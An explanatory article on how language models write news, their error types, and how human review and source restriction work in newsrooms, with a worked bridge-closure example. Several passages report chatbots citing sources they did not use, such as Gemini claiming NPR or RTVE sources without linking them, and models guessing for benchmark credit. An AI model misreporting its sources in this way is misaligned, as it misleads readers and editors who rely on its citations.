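# Human checking and source restriction in news written by language models: what they can and cannot guarantee

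## How does a language model write news, and where can it go wrong?

Automated journalism is the production of news text by software. For years it meant programs that put figures into ready-made sentences about company results, sports scores or earthquakes. Since the early 2020s newsrooms have also used large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to draft and summarise news without ready-made sentences. These models can produce false sentences that read as well as true ones, so newsrooms usually rely on two controls, each of which catches only some errors. Source restriction is a rule or technical limit that lets the model draw only on approved sources, such as an agency feed, a press release or the organisation's own articles. Human review means that a person checks the text before publication or broadcast.

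### Why fluent text can be false

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes how likely each possible word (or piece of a word) is to come next. It adds one of these to the text, then repeats the calculation. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) explains that the model predicts plausible continuations and does not look up verified facts. It produces accurate and invented statements by the same process and with equal confidence, so a reader cannot reliably tell them apart by their wording.

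Invented statements are usually called hallucinations. Researchers define the term in several ways, often as any plausible falsehood. For news that a model writes from approved sources, it is more useful to define a hallucination more narrowly, as any statement by the model that its sources do not support.

Some falsehoods come from the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, list this "garbage in, garbage out" effect as a separate cause of hallucination. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pretraining creates pressure towards errors even when every training sentence is true.

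Their proof goes through a simpler task. Mix valid statements from the training text with an equal share of random errors, and sort the pile into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Roughly, then,

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting.

The exact inequality subtracts two more terms from the right-hand side. One is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. The other measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the language it learned from. Both are small in the case that matters here, a pretrained model and a fact like a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for every right one.

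Language models rarely make spelling or grammar errors, because both follow patterns that make correct text easy to tell from incorrect text. Errors are more likely with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least about the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models make few errors on country capitals, which appear many times in the training text.

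On this account, news is a difficult case because much of it consists of one-off facts. If a council decided yesterday when a bridge will reopen, the model's training text does not contain the date.

Later training reduces hallucination, but the way developers score models encourages it. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's older model o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it answered nearly every question, but it got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined many questions and made far fewer errors.

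When the prompt includes the relevant documents, the model no longer has to produce the date from patterns alone, but it can still misread the documents. Sharpton and colleagues conclude that retrieval and similar tools shift the checking problem but do not remove it.

### One item through the production chain

In this invented example, a local radio station uses a language model to draft its morning bulletins. On Monday the council closes Mill Bridge to motor vehicles because an inspection found a cracked bearing. People can still cross on foot or by bicycle. The council's press release gives 14 May as the expected reopening date. The station's website has an article with the same facts and a quotation from an opposition councillor, Ruth Dane, who blames "years of neglect". The station wants a short item for the seven o'clock bulletin on Tuesday.

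1. Choosing sources. An editor has decided in advance what the model may use: council press releases and the station's own website. If the website were the only approved source, it would be what is here called a source portal.
2. Retrieval. Software searches the approved sources for passages about the bridge and places them in the prompt. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation.
3. Drafting. The model produces three sentences about the closure, the access for pedestrians and cyclists, and the date.
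4. Automated check. A program or a second model compares each sentence with the retrieved passages and flags any that lack support.
5. Human review. The duty editor reads the draft, ideally with the press release and the article open beside it.
6. Sign-off. She records, under her own name, the decision to broadcast.
7. Broadcast. A presenter or a synthetic voice reads the item.
8. Correction. If a listener reports a mistake, the station corrects the next bulletin. It also has to correct the website, or the software may retrieve the same mistake on Wednesday.

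Real newsrooms arrange these steps differently, and some leave out the automated check or combine review with sign-off.

Source restriction acts on the first two steps by determining which documents reach the model. Human review acts on the fifth, once the text is finished. Neither directly controls the drafting, although the choice of documents affects it. An instruction to use only the supplied passages makes departures from them less likely, but the model still draws on its training, so phrases from articles about other bridge closures can end up in the draft.

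### Four kinds of error

The same invented item can go wrong in four ways.

1. The model adds something that no source supports. The draft reads "The bridge closed after a lorry struck it", and neither the press release nor the article mentions a lorry. This is hallucination in the sense defined above.
2. The model repeats a source that is wrong. The engineers planned to reopen the bridge on 14 June, and the press officer typed "May". The draft gives 14 May, exactly as in the release.
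3. The model repeats a source that is out of date. At six on Tuesday morning the council reopens one lane to cars. The press release and the article date from Monday, so at seven the station tells drivers that they cannot cross. The sources were correct when their authors wrote them.
4. Every sentence has a basis in the sources, but the whole misleads. The draft reads: "Years of neglect have closed Mill Bridge. The council expects to reopen it on 14 May." Councillor Dane's accusation has become the station's own statement, and the access for pedestrians and cyclists has dropped out. A listener who walks to work will conclude that she needs another route.

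Researchers use the word "faithfulness" to mean agreement between the model's text and its sources, whether or not the sources are true. A draft that copies a wrong reopening date from the press release is faithful, and so is one that repeats Monday's closure notice on Tuesday morning, when it is out of date. An editor who compares the draft with the approved sources line by line will find neither error, and would have to call the council to catch them.

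The lost attribution in the last example is harder to classify. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) calls it attribution drift, where one person's claim or opinion is presented as fact, and counts it as a form of hallucination. That is reasonable, since no source asserted the claim as fact. Here it belongs with the misleading whole because the words "years of neglect" appear in an approved source, so a quick comparison of phrases will find a match.

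Models that work from documents often add interpretation the documents don't support. Hagar and colleagues gave up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok in the United States to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them, and asked questions a reporter might ask. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The models rarely invented names or numbers, though they fabricated a few quotations. Far more often they added unsupported interpretation, for instance that an article was "written for a general audience", or presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as an undisputed statement about TikTok's dangers. In one answer, ChatGPT described a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

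The sample was small and covered a single topic, and Hagar and colleagues treat their results as a guide to the types of error more than to their rates. The types matter most to an editor, because newsrooms already check names, dates and figures, but most of the errors in this test were in the phrases around them.

### Template-based automation fails differently

Newsrooms published automated stories long before language models could write usable prose, and people sometimes treat that experience as a precedent. In the best-known case, the American news agency Associated Press (AP) announced in June 2014 that software would write most of its stories on US companies' quarterly earnings. *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories* (Colford) is AP's own account of the method. Zacks Investment Research supplied the figures, and a program from Automated Insights turned them into a story of 150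 to 300 words within seconds, using a structure the company had worked out with AP beforehand. Reporters had produced about 300 such stories a quarter, and AP expected the software to produce up to 4,400.

AP began with human review of every story and planned to move to spot checks. *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold* describes how journalists compared the stories with the companies' press releases during testing. From October 2014, stories went directly to the wire. A few months later, the editor in charge, Philana Patterson, said in White's *Automated earnings stories multiply* that testing had turned up "a fair number of errors", but that almost the only remaining cause of errors was a wrong number entered at the start. She also said that AP made far fewer errors than when reporters wrote the stories by hand, but she was assessing AP's own product and gave no counts.

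Her explanation of where errors come from is still plausible because of how a template works. People write the sentences and the rules for choosing among them, and the software fills the gaps. It cannot add a lorry that is missing from the data. If a rule is faulty, every story that uses it has the same fault, and one repair fixes them all. A language model offers no such assurance, because it composes each text afresh and may word the same material differently on a second run. A hundred good drafts are therefore only statistical evidence that the next one will be good.

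What remains for a template are the other three kinds of error, and published mistakes show each of them.

On 21 June 2017 the Los Angeles Times reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara that had actually happened in 1925. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, explains that when the old record was revised, its notification software misread the year as 2025 and sent out an alert. The newspaper's program Quakebot put the alert into its template. The Times told iMediaEthics that Quakebot posts rely on the USGS alone and that an editor reviews each one before publication, but its statement did not cover the review of this one. According to CBS News, the false report never appeared on the USGS website, so checking there would have raised doubts.

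AP's July 2015 story on Netflix is a likely example of an error caused by an outdated source. AP reported that Netflix had earned 6 cents a share and missed a forecast of 32 cents, but the company had beaten the forecast. Netflix had just split each share into seven, and Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* suggested that the software had compared the new earnings with a forecast from before the split. AP had not confirmed the cause at that point. A second mistake in the story, quoted in Business Insider's *Humans*, supports the suspicion. AP wrote that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since January, although they had roughly doubled. If a share price doubles and each share is then split into seven, the new price is two sevenths of the original, which looks like a drop of 71%.

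An automated story can leave out important news even when its data are correct. In August 2017 the sportswear company Under Armour announced a restructuring with layoffs, at a cost of $110 million to $130 million, and its shares fell 10% that day. AP's automated story gave the quarterly loss and noted that the results had exceeded expectations, but it left out the restructuring. *What can't be captured by a computer writing earnings stories* (Roush, 2017) excerpts an article in which Max Frumes, founder of the company Quant Media, complained about the omission. A template can include only the kinds of information its designers planned for. A language model that received the full press release could have included the layoffs, which is an advantage of free text, but it could also have described them wrongly.

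### What "guarantee" can mean

When a news organisation promises that a person checks everything, or that its model uses only trusted sources, listeners may take this as a guarantee. "Guarantee" can mean three different promises.

The most ambitious guarantee is that there will be no errors. A sufficiently narrow system can avoid hallucination, though not every error. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would not hallucinate. It would still repeat any mistake in its list, and it would leave almost every question unanswered. Milder restrictions also block some correct answers. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of the time answer each question twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed. This reduced the number of both wrong and right answers.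 The USGS reports the same trade-off with automatic earthquake alerts, where stricter quality standards also hold back genuine alerts.

A more modest promise is a measured upper limit on errors, for instance that at most one item in a hundred contains a factual mistake. If an editor picks 300 broadcast items at random, checks each against the facts and finds no mistakes, a standard statistical rule lets her be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. This figure covers only mistakes her check could detect, so if she compared the items only with the approved sources, it does not cover mistakes caused by wrong or outdated sources. It also holds only while the model, the sources and the type of story stay much the same.

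The third promise is that somebody answers for errors. Editorial responsibility means that a named person or organisation accepts the duty to correct errors, explain them and bear the consequences. Sign-off identifies who has that duty. AP's Lou Ferrara gave this kind of guarantee when the Netflix story went wrong, telling reporters that "any time there's an error we fix it". This guarantee is useful, but readers cannot infer from it how many errors there will be. The radio station can correct the reopening date at eight o'clock and apologise, but a driver who heard only the seven o'clock bulletin will still turn up at Mill Bridge on 14 May.

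## Which controls do newsrooms use?

Most of the newsrooms described here promise that a person checks the model's text before publication or broadcast, but the information and time that person has vary widely. Traffic staff at one Australian radio group receive each script with the road data behind it, while at another group one newsreader reportedly checks and voices 39 bulletins a day. Approved sources range from a single reporter's notes to whatever the software finds online. Most accounts come from managers or suppliers, who want their systems to look well controlled, and few include figures.

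### Broadcasters

Australian Radio Network (ARN) used to get its traffic reports from an outside company and now produces them with AI. Page (2026), in *Australian Radio Network partners with Arinco on AI-created traffic bulletin workflow*, describes a chain of "agents", programs built on AI models that each do one job. Some analyse traffic incidents and flow, and pass the relevant information to an agent that writes the bulletin. Another compares the script with the source information and checks whether it suits radio, so the script can go back for changes before the software produces any audio. ARN staff then receive the recording, script and source information together, and can edit the bulletin before approving it for broadcast.

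This chain combines source restriction, an automated check, human review and sign-off. The operator doesn't have to search for the material to compare the script with, because it arrives in the same package.

ARN tried the system in six markets over four weeks. It completed about 500 generation runs, operators approved about 190 bulletins, and about 170 reached the stations' playout systems, which put audio on air. Page does not explain what happened to the other 310 or so runs, so they cannot all be counted as bulletins that staff rejected. Some may have contained errors. Others may have been repeated attempts at one bulletin, tests of a voice, or reports that went out of date before anyone approved them. The developers were still adjusting the timing, local pronunciations and handling of changing traffic information during the project. It is also unclear how many of the 190 bulletins needed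 editing before approval, and how many errors the operators missed. The figures do show that approval was a separate step and that the software did not send everything to air.

ARN's reasons were commercial. It wanted to own its traffic reports and earn more from them. It estimated that producing them in-house would otherwise take 24 full-time employees, at about $3.8 million a year. Page's account comes from ARN's head of technology and from Arinco, the contractor. It does not include the operators' views or what the stations tell listeners about the use of AI.

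Several insiders at Southern Cross Austereo, another Australian radio group, told the trade publication Mediaweek that newsroom redundancies were directly connected to a new workflow in which AI helps collate and script the bulletins. The company described the change as "evolving the way we gather and prepare news bulletins" and said its goal was efficiency. James Cridland, who writes about the radio business, relays reports from Mediaweek and the television programme Media Watch that the software takes local news from online sources, and that one newsreader checks and voices 39 local bulletins a day for four regions.

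If that person works an eight-hour shift, each bulletin gets about 12 minutes, including the recording. Cridland suspects that the newsreader does not voice every bulletin in full, which would leave somewhat more time for checking. He also points to the incentive for such a system, since Australian rules require local stations to broadcast at least 62.5 minutes of bulletins a week and news is expensive to produce.

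The Mexican broadcaster Grupo Fórmula runs a small system that people supervise and plans a far larger one. Its director of technology, Oswaldo Aguilar Castro, described both in the Reuters Institute's *Meet NAT, the AI-generated presenter offering soft news to Mexican audiences* (2024). The company's AI avatars are NAT, who presents entertainment, SOFI, who presents politics, and MAX, who presents sport. Each presents at least five or six short stories a day, aimed at young people who do not watch conventional newscasts. Five people work on NAT alone, from creating the stories to post-production.

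Aguilar said that humans oversee the final step of every story, and that the audience needs to learn this. He concluded from this oversight that the information is "precise", but gave no count of errors found or corrected. He also did not name any approved sources for the avatars or explain how much of their text a model writes. On jobs, he argued that the avatars require a large team and said the company has no plans to replace its well-known presenters.

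The larger plan, as of August 2024, was a news website whose software would search for news worldwide, decide what mattered and write about 200 articles an hour. A person would read each article and decide whether to publish it. A single reader would have about 18 seconds per article. If each article took three minutes, the company would need ten people working without a break, and even three minutes is too short to telephone anyone who was there. With sources this broad, the site would have to rely almost entirely on human review. Daniel Anstandig, head of the technology company Futuri Media, proposed using similarly broad sources for radio. In the Reuters Institute's *Is it possible to build a local radio station powered by AI?*, he claimed that his tool could create a local feed from 250,000 news sources and have an AI host present it.

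### Broadcast experiments and what listeners knew

On 27 April 2023, from 6 am to 7 pm, the Swiss public station Couleur 3 broadcast AI-written scripts in the cloned voices of its presenters, along with some AI-generated music. The station's head, Antoine Multone, says in the Reuters Institute's *The day AI clones took over a Swiss radio station* that the team was "really scared" of putting fake news on air, so people read everything before broadcast. The team had three months to prepare, and Couleur 3 is mainly a music and comedy station, so we can infer little from it about whether a newsroom could do the same for a bulletin written half an hour before broadcast.

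Listeners heard the programme for six hours before the station explained it at noon. Some asked for the humans back and others were impressed. Multone thought the voices were excellent but the comedy wasn't funny. According to Multone, who manages the staff, about half of them had been curious beforehand and the other half somewhat scared, but afterwards everyone was proud of the attempt and understood that the station was not trying to become "a new, low-cost radio". The station later adopted guidelines under which a person checks whatever AI produces and the station tells listeners when something they hear was made with AI.

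An experiment in the Basque Country offers better evidence, because university researchers interviewed the journalists and tested listeners. On 23 May 2024 the public station Euskadi Irratia included just over three minutes of AI-made news about the European elections in its morning programme. A Basque language model called Latxa wrote the text, and three journalists allowed their voices to be cloned. The broadcaster did not identify these items as AI-made during the programme but explained the experiment online afterwards.

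For *Noticias con inteligencia artificial* (2025), Orbegozo Terradillos, Larrondo Ureta and Peña Fernández played volunteers a 12-minute version of the programme. Of the 98 who had not already heard about the experiment, only 22% said they had clearly noticed the AI. Of three regular listeners who wrote to the station during the broadcast, one assumed there was a technical fault. The volunteers were recruited through personal contacts and social media, so the percentage may not hold for the whole audience. Still, a station cannot rely on its listeners to recognise AI-made news and treat it with extra caution.

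The journalists told the researchers that their employer had no guidelines for using AI to generate content. They had no technical training and did not know how the outside laboratories' software worked. One was uneasy about a future in which nobody can tell which items a professional conceived and supervised. The same journalist was willing to automate repetitive items such as traffic and weather, as long as journalists kept their editorial judgement and stayed close to listeners.

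The Polish station OFF Radio Kraków went further in October 2024. ABC News' *Polish radio station replaces journalists with AI 'presenters'* reports that it relaunched with three AI presenters weeks after letting its journalists go. According to Pethe and Gołuchowski (2025), in *Sztuczna inteligencja w radiu regionalnym i lokalnym*, the software produced both sides of the presenters' interviews in real time. One of the guests was a simulation of the poet Wisława Szymborska, who died in 2012. If this account is right, nobody could have read the words before broadcast. (Pethe and Gołuchowski disclose that they used ChatGPT and other AI tools in preparing their book.)

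They also criticise the station for not adequately warning listeners that the guests were artificial, although the announcement that ABC News quotes called the presenters "virtual characters created by AI". The station ended the experiment on 28 October, after complaints to the broadcasting regulator and a petition to the culture ministry with more than 22,000 signatures.

### The newsroom's own articles as the source

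None of these broadcasters describes limiting its model to a source portal (the station's own website), but the idea appears in advice to stations and in prototypes. *Choosing sources*, Aiir's guide for stations that use its RadioNewsAI software, lists a station's own website first among ideal sources. It also tells stations to get permission before using other organisations' material and makes them responsible for checking what they broadcast. A station that used only its own website and checked every script would have both controls, but the guide is a recommendation, not evidence that any station does this.

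The German international broadcaster Deutsche Welle has built a similar prototype. DW's *AI-Driven News Radio* presents the Podcast Creator, which lets journalists assemble a short audio news programme from previously published material.

The closest working example is a set of five newsletters that the news site Business Insider has launched on narrow topics such as the future of driving. According to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*, AI searches the company's own site, takes account of what readers engage with and drafts each newsletter. The newsletters are mostly links, so they contain little text that could be wrong. An editor "can modify" the draft before it goes out, which is weaker than a rule that an editor must read and approve it.

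### Drafts from notes and press releases

At Cleveland.com, the online home of Cleveland's newspaper The Plain Dealer, the reporter supplies the source. In January 2026 the paper hired an editor to run an AI "rewrite desk". The name recalls the newsroom desk where journalists once took reporters' notes by telephone and turned them into articles. The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* gives the steps:

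1. The reporter gathers the facts, types up notes and quotations and sends them to the desk. For simple items the material may be only a press release.
2. The desk's editor prompts a generative AI tool to write a full draft, then reviews it.
3. The reporter reviews the draft again before publication.

The desk mostly produces short, straightforward stories from three suburban counties, and the paper expects the reporters there to file four a day. The byline includes the reporter's name and "Advance Local Express Desk", and the article ends with a note that AI tools assisted and that staff reviewed it.

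The reporter's second look adds knowledge of the story that an outside checker lacks. Hannah Drown, who covers one of the counties, filed notes on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers, and the desk turned them into a 600-word article. If a draft had changed "possible" to "planned", the editor would have had to compare it with the notes to notice, while Drown could have recognized the error from memory. She could also have noticed if her notes had left something out.

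At the British regional publisher Newsquest, "AI-assisted reporters" produce and check AI-written stories. Maher, in *Newsquest now employing 36 ‘AI-assisted reporters’*, reports that the company had seven of them at the end of 2023. They enter a press release or other information in one box of their publishing software, and an AI-written story appears in another. They must then check the facts and quotations. Having both boxes on one screen lets them quickly see whether the story matches the release, but for a press release they have no interview of their own to compare it with. Maher's account is based on remarks by Toby Granville, Newsquest's editorial development director, at an industry conference. It does not say how many stories each reporter produces, whether any needed correction, or whether they are labelled for readers.

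Business Insider began publishing AI-generated stories in December 2025, in a month-long pilot under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk". The subjects range from obituaries of chief executives to political briefs and the Powerball jackpot. An obituary is riskier than a jackpot story because it contains dozens of facts and a judgement about what mattered in someone's life, whereas a jackpot is one number that an editor can look up in seconds. TheWrap describes the control only in general terms, as oversight by human editors. Readers who notice the byline can see that AI was used.

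### Editors' reasons and staff objections

Editors mostly defend these systems by pointing to the time they save. Cleveland.com's editor, Chris Quinn, wrote in a column that freeing reporters from writing gives each of them an extra day a week. They can spend that time on what the software cannot do, such as having coffee with a mayor or police chief. His newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71, and the rewrite desk has let it restore some local coverage in places where it had closed offices. Quinn also credits the paper's wider use of AI with bringing in money and helping to keep staff. He says one tool that turns the reporters' podcasts into articles generated more than 10 million page views in a year.

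Granville makes a similar case at Newsquest, where AI-assisted reporters free their colleagues to knock on doors and find original stories. The AI-assisted reporters also help fill newspapers that have fewer advertisements than before. At Business Insider, editor-in-chief Jamie Heller wants to use AI for quick stories where more reporting would not "add a ton of value". She says AI cannot match reporters at building trust or witnessing events.

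These are serious reasons, especially for a local paper that would otherwise offer no coverage. But every minute of checking reduces the saving, and a check that repeated the reporting would eliminate it. Editors therefore have a financial reason to keep the check short, even when they want it to work.

Staff have several objections, including that the review may be thinner than readers believe. Four current and former Plain Dealer journalists, who spoke anonymously for fear of retribution, told The Spokesman-Review that growing reliance on AI had harmed quality and morale. One said that the AI-generated stories had minimal guardrails despite claims of thorough editing and fact-checking. Quinn answered that a reporter and an editor review every story AI drafts, and that the rewrite desk had not had an embarrassing mistake. These statements could both be true, because "reviewed" could mean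 a line-by-line comparison with the notes or a quick read for anything odd. Only a record of what reviewers changed would show which it was.

Training and jobs are the other main concerns. A Plain Dealer staffer worried that young journalists would lose valuable practice, and one job applicant withdrew from a reporting fellowship on learning that it involved no writing. Losing this practice could eventually weaken human review, since people learn to spot misleading sentences partly by writing and correcting their own. Another Plain Dealer staffer pointed out that the "busy work" Quinn wants AI to take over, such as transcribing and copyediting, used to be someone's job. At Business Insider, which had laid off a fifth of its staff earlier in 2025, an employee told a union rally that people felt "very threatened" by the introduction of AI.

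Another Plain Dealer journalist was criticised in an annual performance review for not using AI enough, despite efforts to adopt it. Such pressure could weaken human checking, because people pushed to use a tool may hesitate to reject what it produces.

The critics are few and anonymous, so they may not represent most of the staff, and some colleagues disagree with them. Drown calls the tool a teammate and says she still outlines the story and decides what the news is. Granville says that Newsquest's AI-assisted reporters chose the work because they prefer it to traditional reporting, that they get half a day of AI training a week, and that they can switch back. But he is speaking for the reporters, as Multone did for his staff at Couleur 3.

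### Stations without journalists

Some outlets publish without review by journalists. Fieiras Ceide, Fernández Lombao and Túñez López (2025), in *Journalism without journalists*, searched for complete media outlets that AI runs almost entirely and found two, Intar Radio and NewsGPT, which produce and distribute their content with minimal human oversight. The researchers interviewed one executive from each and examined the outlets' websites and content. They say that NewsGPT cross-validates information, which would be an automated check. Intar Radio concentrates on entertainment and motivation and does not aim for the same rigour. The study's qualitative method can describe how the outlets work, but it cannot measure how often they are wrong.

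Both outlets say openly that they use AI, unlike many traditional media. A label is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone checked the text. Cleveland.com at least claims a staff review in its note, but listeners told only that AI made a programme cannot tell whether anyone checked it. Fieiras Ceide and colleagues conclude that such outlets fill niches and do not try to replace traditional media. That may limit the harm of an unchecked error in a motivational segment, but it would help little if the same station announced that a closed bridge was open. Germany was stricter and required human supervision and transparency when it approved the station Absolut Radio AI.

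### Documented controls and stated policy

Some newsrooms have published rules without describing how staff apply them to a particular story. WYSU (2026) reports that Scripps, an American television company, allows journalists at its Cleveland station WEWS to use only its internal AI platform. This restricts the tools but not necessarily the sources, since an approved program can still draw on its training or on unreliable documents. The American public broadcaster WFIU/WTIU lets staff ask a public language model to research a topic but tells them to verify every fact independently. This rule is stricter than comparing a draft with one press release, but it depends on staff having time to follow it. The New York Times bars AI from writing articles, though reporters may use it to search large collections of documents.

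The table lists a control as documented if someone has given a count, the public can see it, or a person who works with the system or has studied it has described the control in use. Rules, general assurances and plans are listed as stated policy. Many entries in the second column still rely on the organisation's own account.

| System | Documented | Stated policy or plan | Who supplied the account |
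|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Radio Network, traffic bulletins | In the pilot, operators approved about 190 bulletins from about 500 runs | Staff remain responsible for what goes to air | The network and its contractor |
| Southern Cross Austereo, local news | Reportedly one newsreader for 39 bulletins a day | Efficiency in preparing bulletins | Insiders, trade press and the company |
| Grupo Fórmula, avatars and planned website | Five people work on NAT; no count of checks | A person oversees the last step, even at 200 articles an hour | Its director of technology |
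| Couleur 3, one day in 2023 | Staff read all scripts before air; listeners learned of the AI at noon | Later guidelines require human checks and disclosure | The head of the station |
| Euskadi Irratia, three minutes of news in 2024 | No notice on air | No guidelines at the time | University researchers and staff |
| Cleveland.com, drafts from notes | Note and byline on each article; one reporter describes her part | An editor and the reporter review every draft; one staffer disputes how thoroughly | The editor, named and anonymous staff |
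| Newsquest, drafts from press releases | Software shows the source beside the draft | Reporters check facts and quotations | Its editorial development director |
| Business Insider AI News Desk | AI byline on each story | Editors oversee the stories | Its editor-in-chief and TheWrap's reporting |
| Intar Radio | AI use declared; minimal human oversight | Little human intervention by design | Its chief executive and university researchers |
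| WEWS (Scripps) | Internal AI platform in use | Journalists may use no other AI platform | The station |
| WFIU/WTIU | None | Staff verify every fact from a public model | Its written policy |

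## What does restricting the model to approved sources prevent?

Source restriction keeps unsuitable documents away from the model. If a radio station's software can search only council press releases and the station's own website, a rumour on a neighbourhood forum cannot enter the draft through the search. The restriction also makes checking easier, because the duty editor knows where each statement should have come from. It protects much less against statements that no document supports, because the same model still writes the draft.

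### From press release to sentence

In retrieval-augmented generation, seven steps lie between the press release about Mill Bridge and the finished, sourced draft. Each step can go wrong even when the press release is accurate.

The software first splits every document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because short passages are easier to search and take up less of the prompt. A split can separate a quotation from its speaker. For example, one passage of the station's article might end with "This is what years of neglect look like", and the next might begin with "said Ruth Dane, the opposition councillor". If the search returns only the first passage, the model's prompt will contain the quotation without the attribution. Developers often let neighbouring passages overlap, which makes such losses rarer.

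In the next step, indexing, a separate model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The search cannot find anything missing from this index, such as a press release that arrived after the last update. Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025), in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, tested a document search system for investigative reporters and found that garbled text from poor scans sometimes kept the models from locating relevant passages. But the models also extracted exact figures from damaged tables, so garbled text did not always prevent accurate results.

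For the search itself, the software turns the request into an embedding as well and compares it with the stored passages. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the request's list of numbers and d is the passage's. To get q · d, the software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It then divides by the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The highest possible score is 1.

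Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how an old article can outrank a new press release. Suppose the request is (3, 4), Monday's press release is (4, 3), and an article about a 2022 closure of the same bridge is (6, 8). The press release scores 24/25 = 0.96 and the old article scores 50/50 = 1. The formula compares subject matter but not dates or truth, so developers have to add a date filter if they want one.

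The software then ranks the passages, sometimes with a slower and more precise model, and keeps the top few. If it keeps five and the sentence about pedestrians and cyclists is in the sixth, the draft will probably leave them out, and an editor who sees only those five will not notice. The reporters' search system had a similar weakness. In a test collection that mixed architectural drawings with legal filings, the searches focused on the main themes, building plans and permits, and missed other material that might have been valuable.

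The selected passages go into the prompt with an instruction and the request. They may have lost their date, the heading "Opinion" or the name of the comedy programme they came from, and a broadcaster's website contains plenty of material that is not news. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public service broadcasters, found such mix-ups in their study of four chatbots, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). One answer about Tesla relied partly on a satirical Radio France column without marking it as satire. The German broadcaster ARD asked why chatbots cited its audience forums instead of its news articles.

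When the model writes from approved sources, it may drop a qualification, wrongly combine facts from two passages, or apply a figure more broadly than the source does. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which catalogues errors from the same study, includes a ChatGPT answer that gave seven cases of bird flu for "the UK and Europe", when the figure was for the UK alone. An editor who checked only the number against the source would have approved the sentence.

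The last step is to cite the source. In the reporters' search system, the software calculates a key for each passage from its text, so a citation either leads to the exact passage or visibly fails. But a working citation proves only that the passage exists. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, who took part in the EBU study, coined the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look like research but don't support the statement.

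Chatbots that search the open web often fail to provide working links. In September 2025, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven of them every day for Québec's five most important news events, with a link for each. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, only 311 of the 839 links led to an article, and only 142 of those articles fully matched the chatbot's summary. Software that attaches citations from a closed index can prevent dead links, but it cannot ensure that the summary matches the article.

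### What the model learned stays in the model

Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers with which it computes the next word. Retrieval leaves the weights alone and changes only the prompt. In symbols, the model computes

p(next word | instruction, passages, draft so far; θ)

where θ stands for the weights. The passages make words that agree with them more likely, often by a wide margin. But θ is still in the formula, so if reports of bridge closures in the training text often mention a lorry, "lorry" keeps some probability.

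A newsroom that promises its model uses "only our own articles" may mean different things by this. It may only have put an instruction in the prompt, which makes the model more likely to keep to those articles but doesn't force it to.

It may instead have set a technical limit on the input, so that the search software can reach only the approved collection and the model has no access to the web. An engineer can test this by requesting a document outside the collection and confirming that the software does not return it. But limiting what goes into the prompt does not control what the model writes.

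An even stricter rule would limit the output to sentences copied word for word from approved documents. That would prevent invented wording, but a copied sentence can mislead out of context, and the station would lose most of the benefit of a model that writes. A looser rule would let the model write freely and reject any sentence that the passages don't support. A person or program would then have to judge whether a passage supports a sentence, and that judgement can also be wrong.

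Experiments on source restrictions mostly show which errors remain. The three main studies below did not ask the same models the same questions without the restriction, so they cannot show how many errors it prevents.

### Telling a chatbot which sources to use

The EBU and BBC study tested chatbots whose sources were restricted only by an instruction. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, beginning each question with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible". Many of the broadcasters normally block these chatbots from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

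The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), calls all of these misrepresentation, which is too strong. The 45% includes sourcing problems, which affected 31% of answers and could be as minor as a missing link. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Among the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies.

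Gemini often claimed to use the requested source without linking to the relevant page. In 54% of its answers, the journalists noted phrases such as "according to RTVE" with a link to a different organisation or no link to a specific page. One answer promised a breakdown "drawing from NPR sources" and listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR, the American public broadcaster. The EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to the wording of the request, but cannot be sure. No other chatbot had this problem in more than 4% of its answers, so an editor cannot assume that an instruction will work with one product because it works with another.

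Sometimes the answers wrongly said that a broadcaster had not covered a story. In another case, the Georgian broadcaster GPB had nothing on its website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but Perplexity answered that, according to the site, he had not. A newsroom with a closed collection should watch for the same error, because a gap in its own coverage is not evidence that something did not happen.

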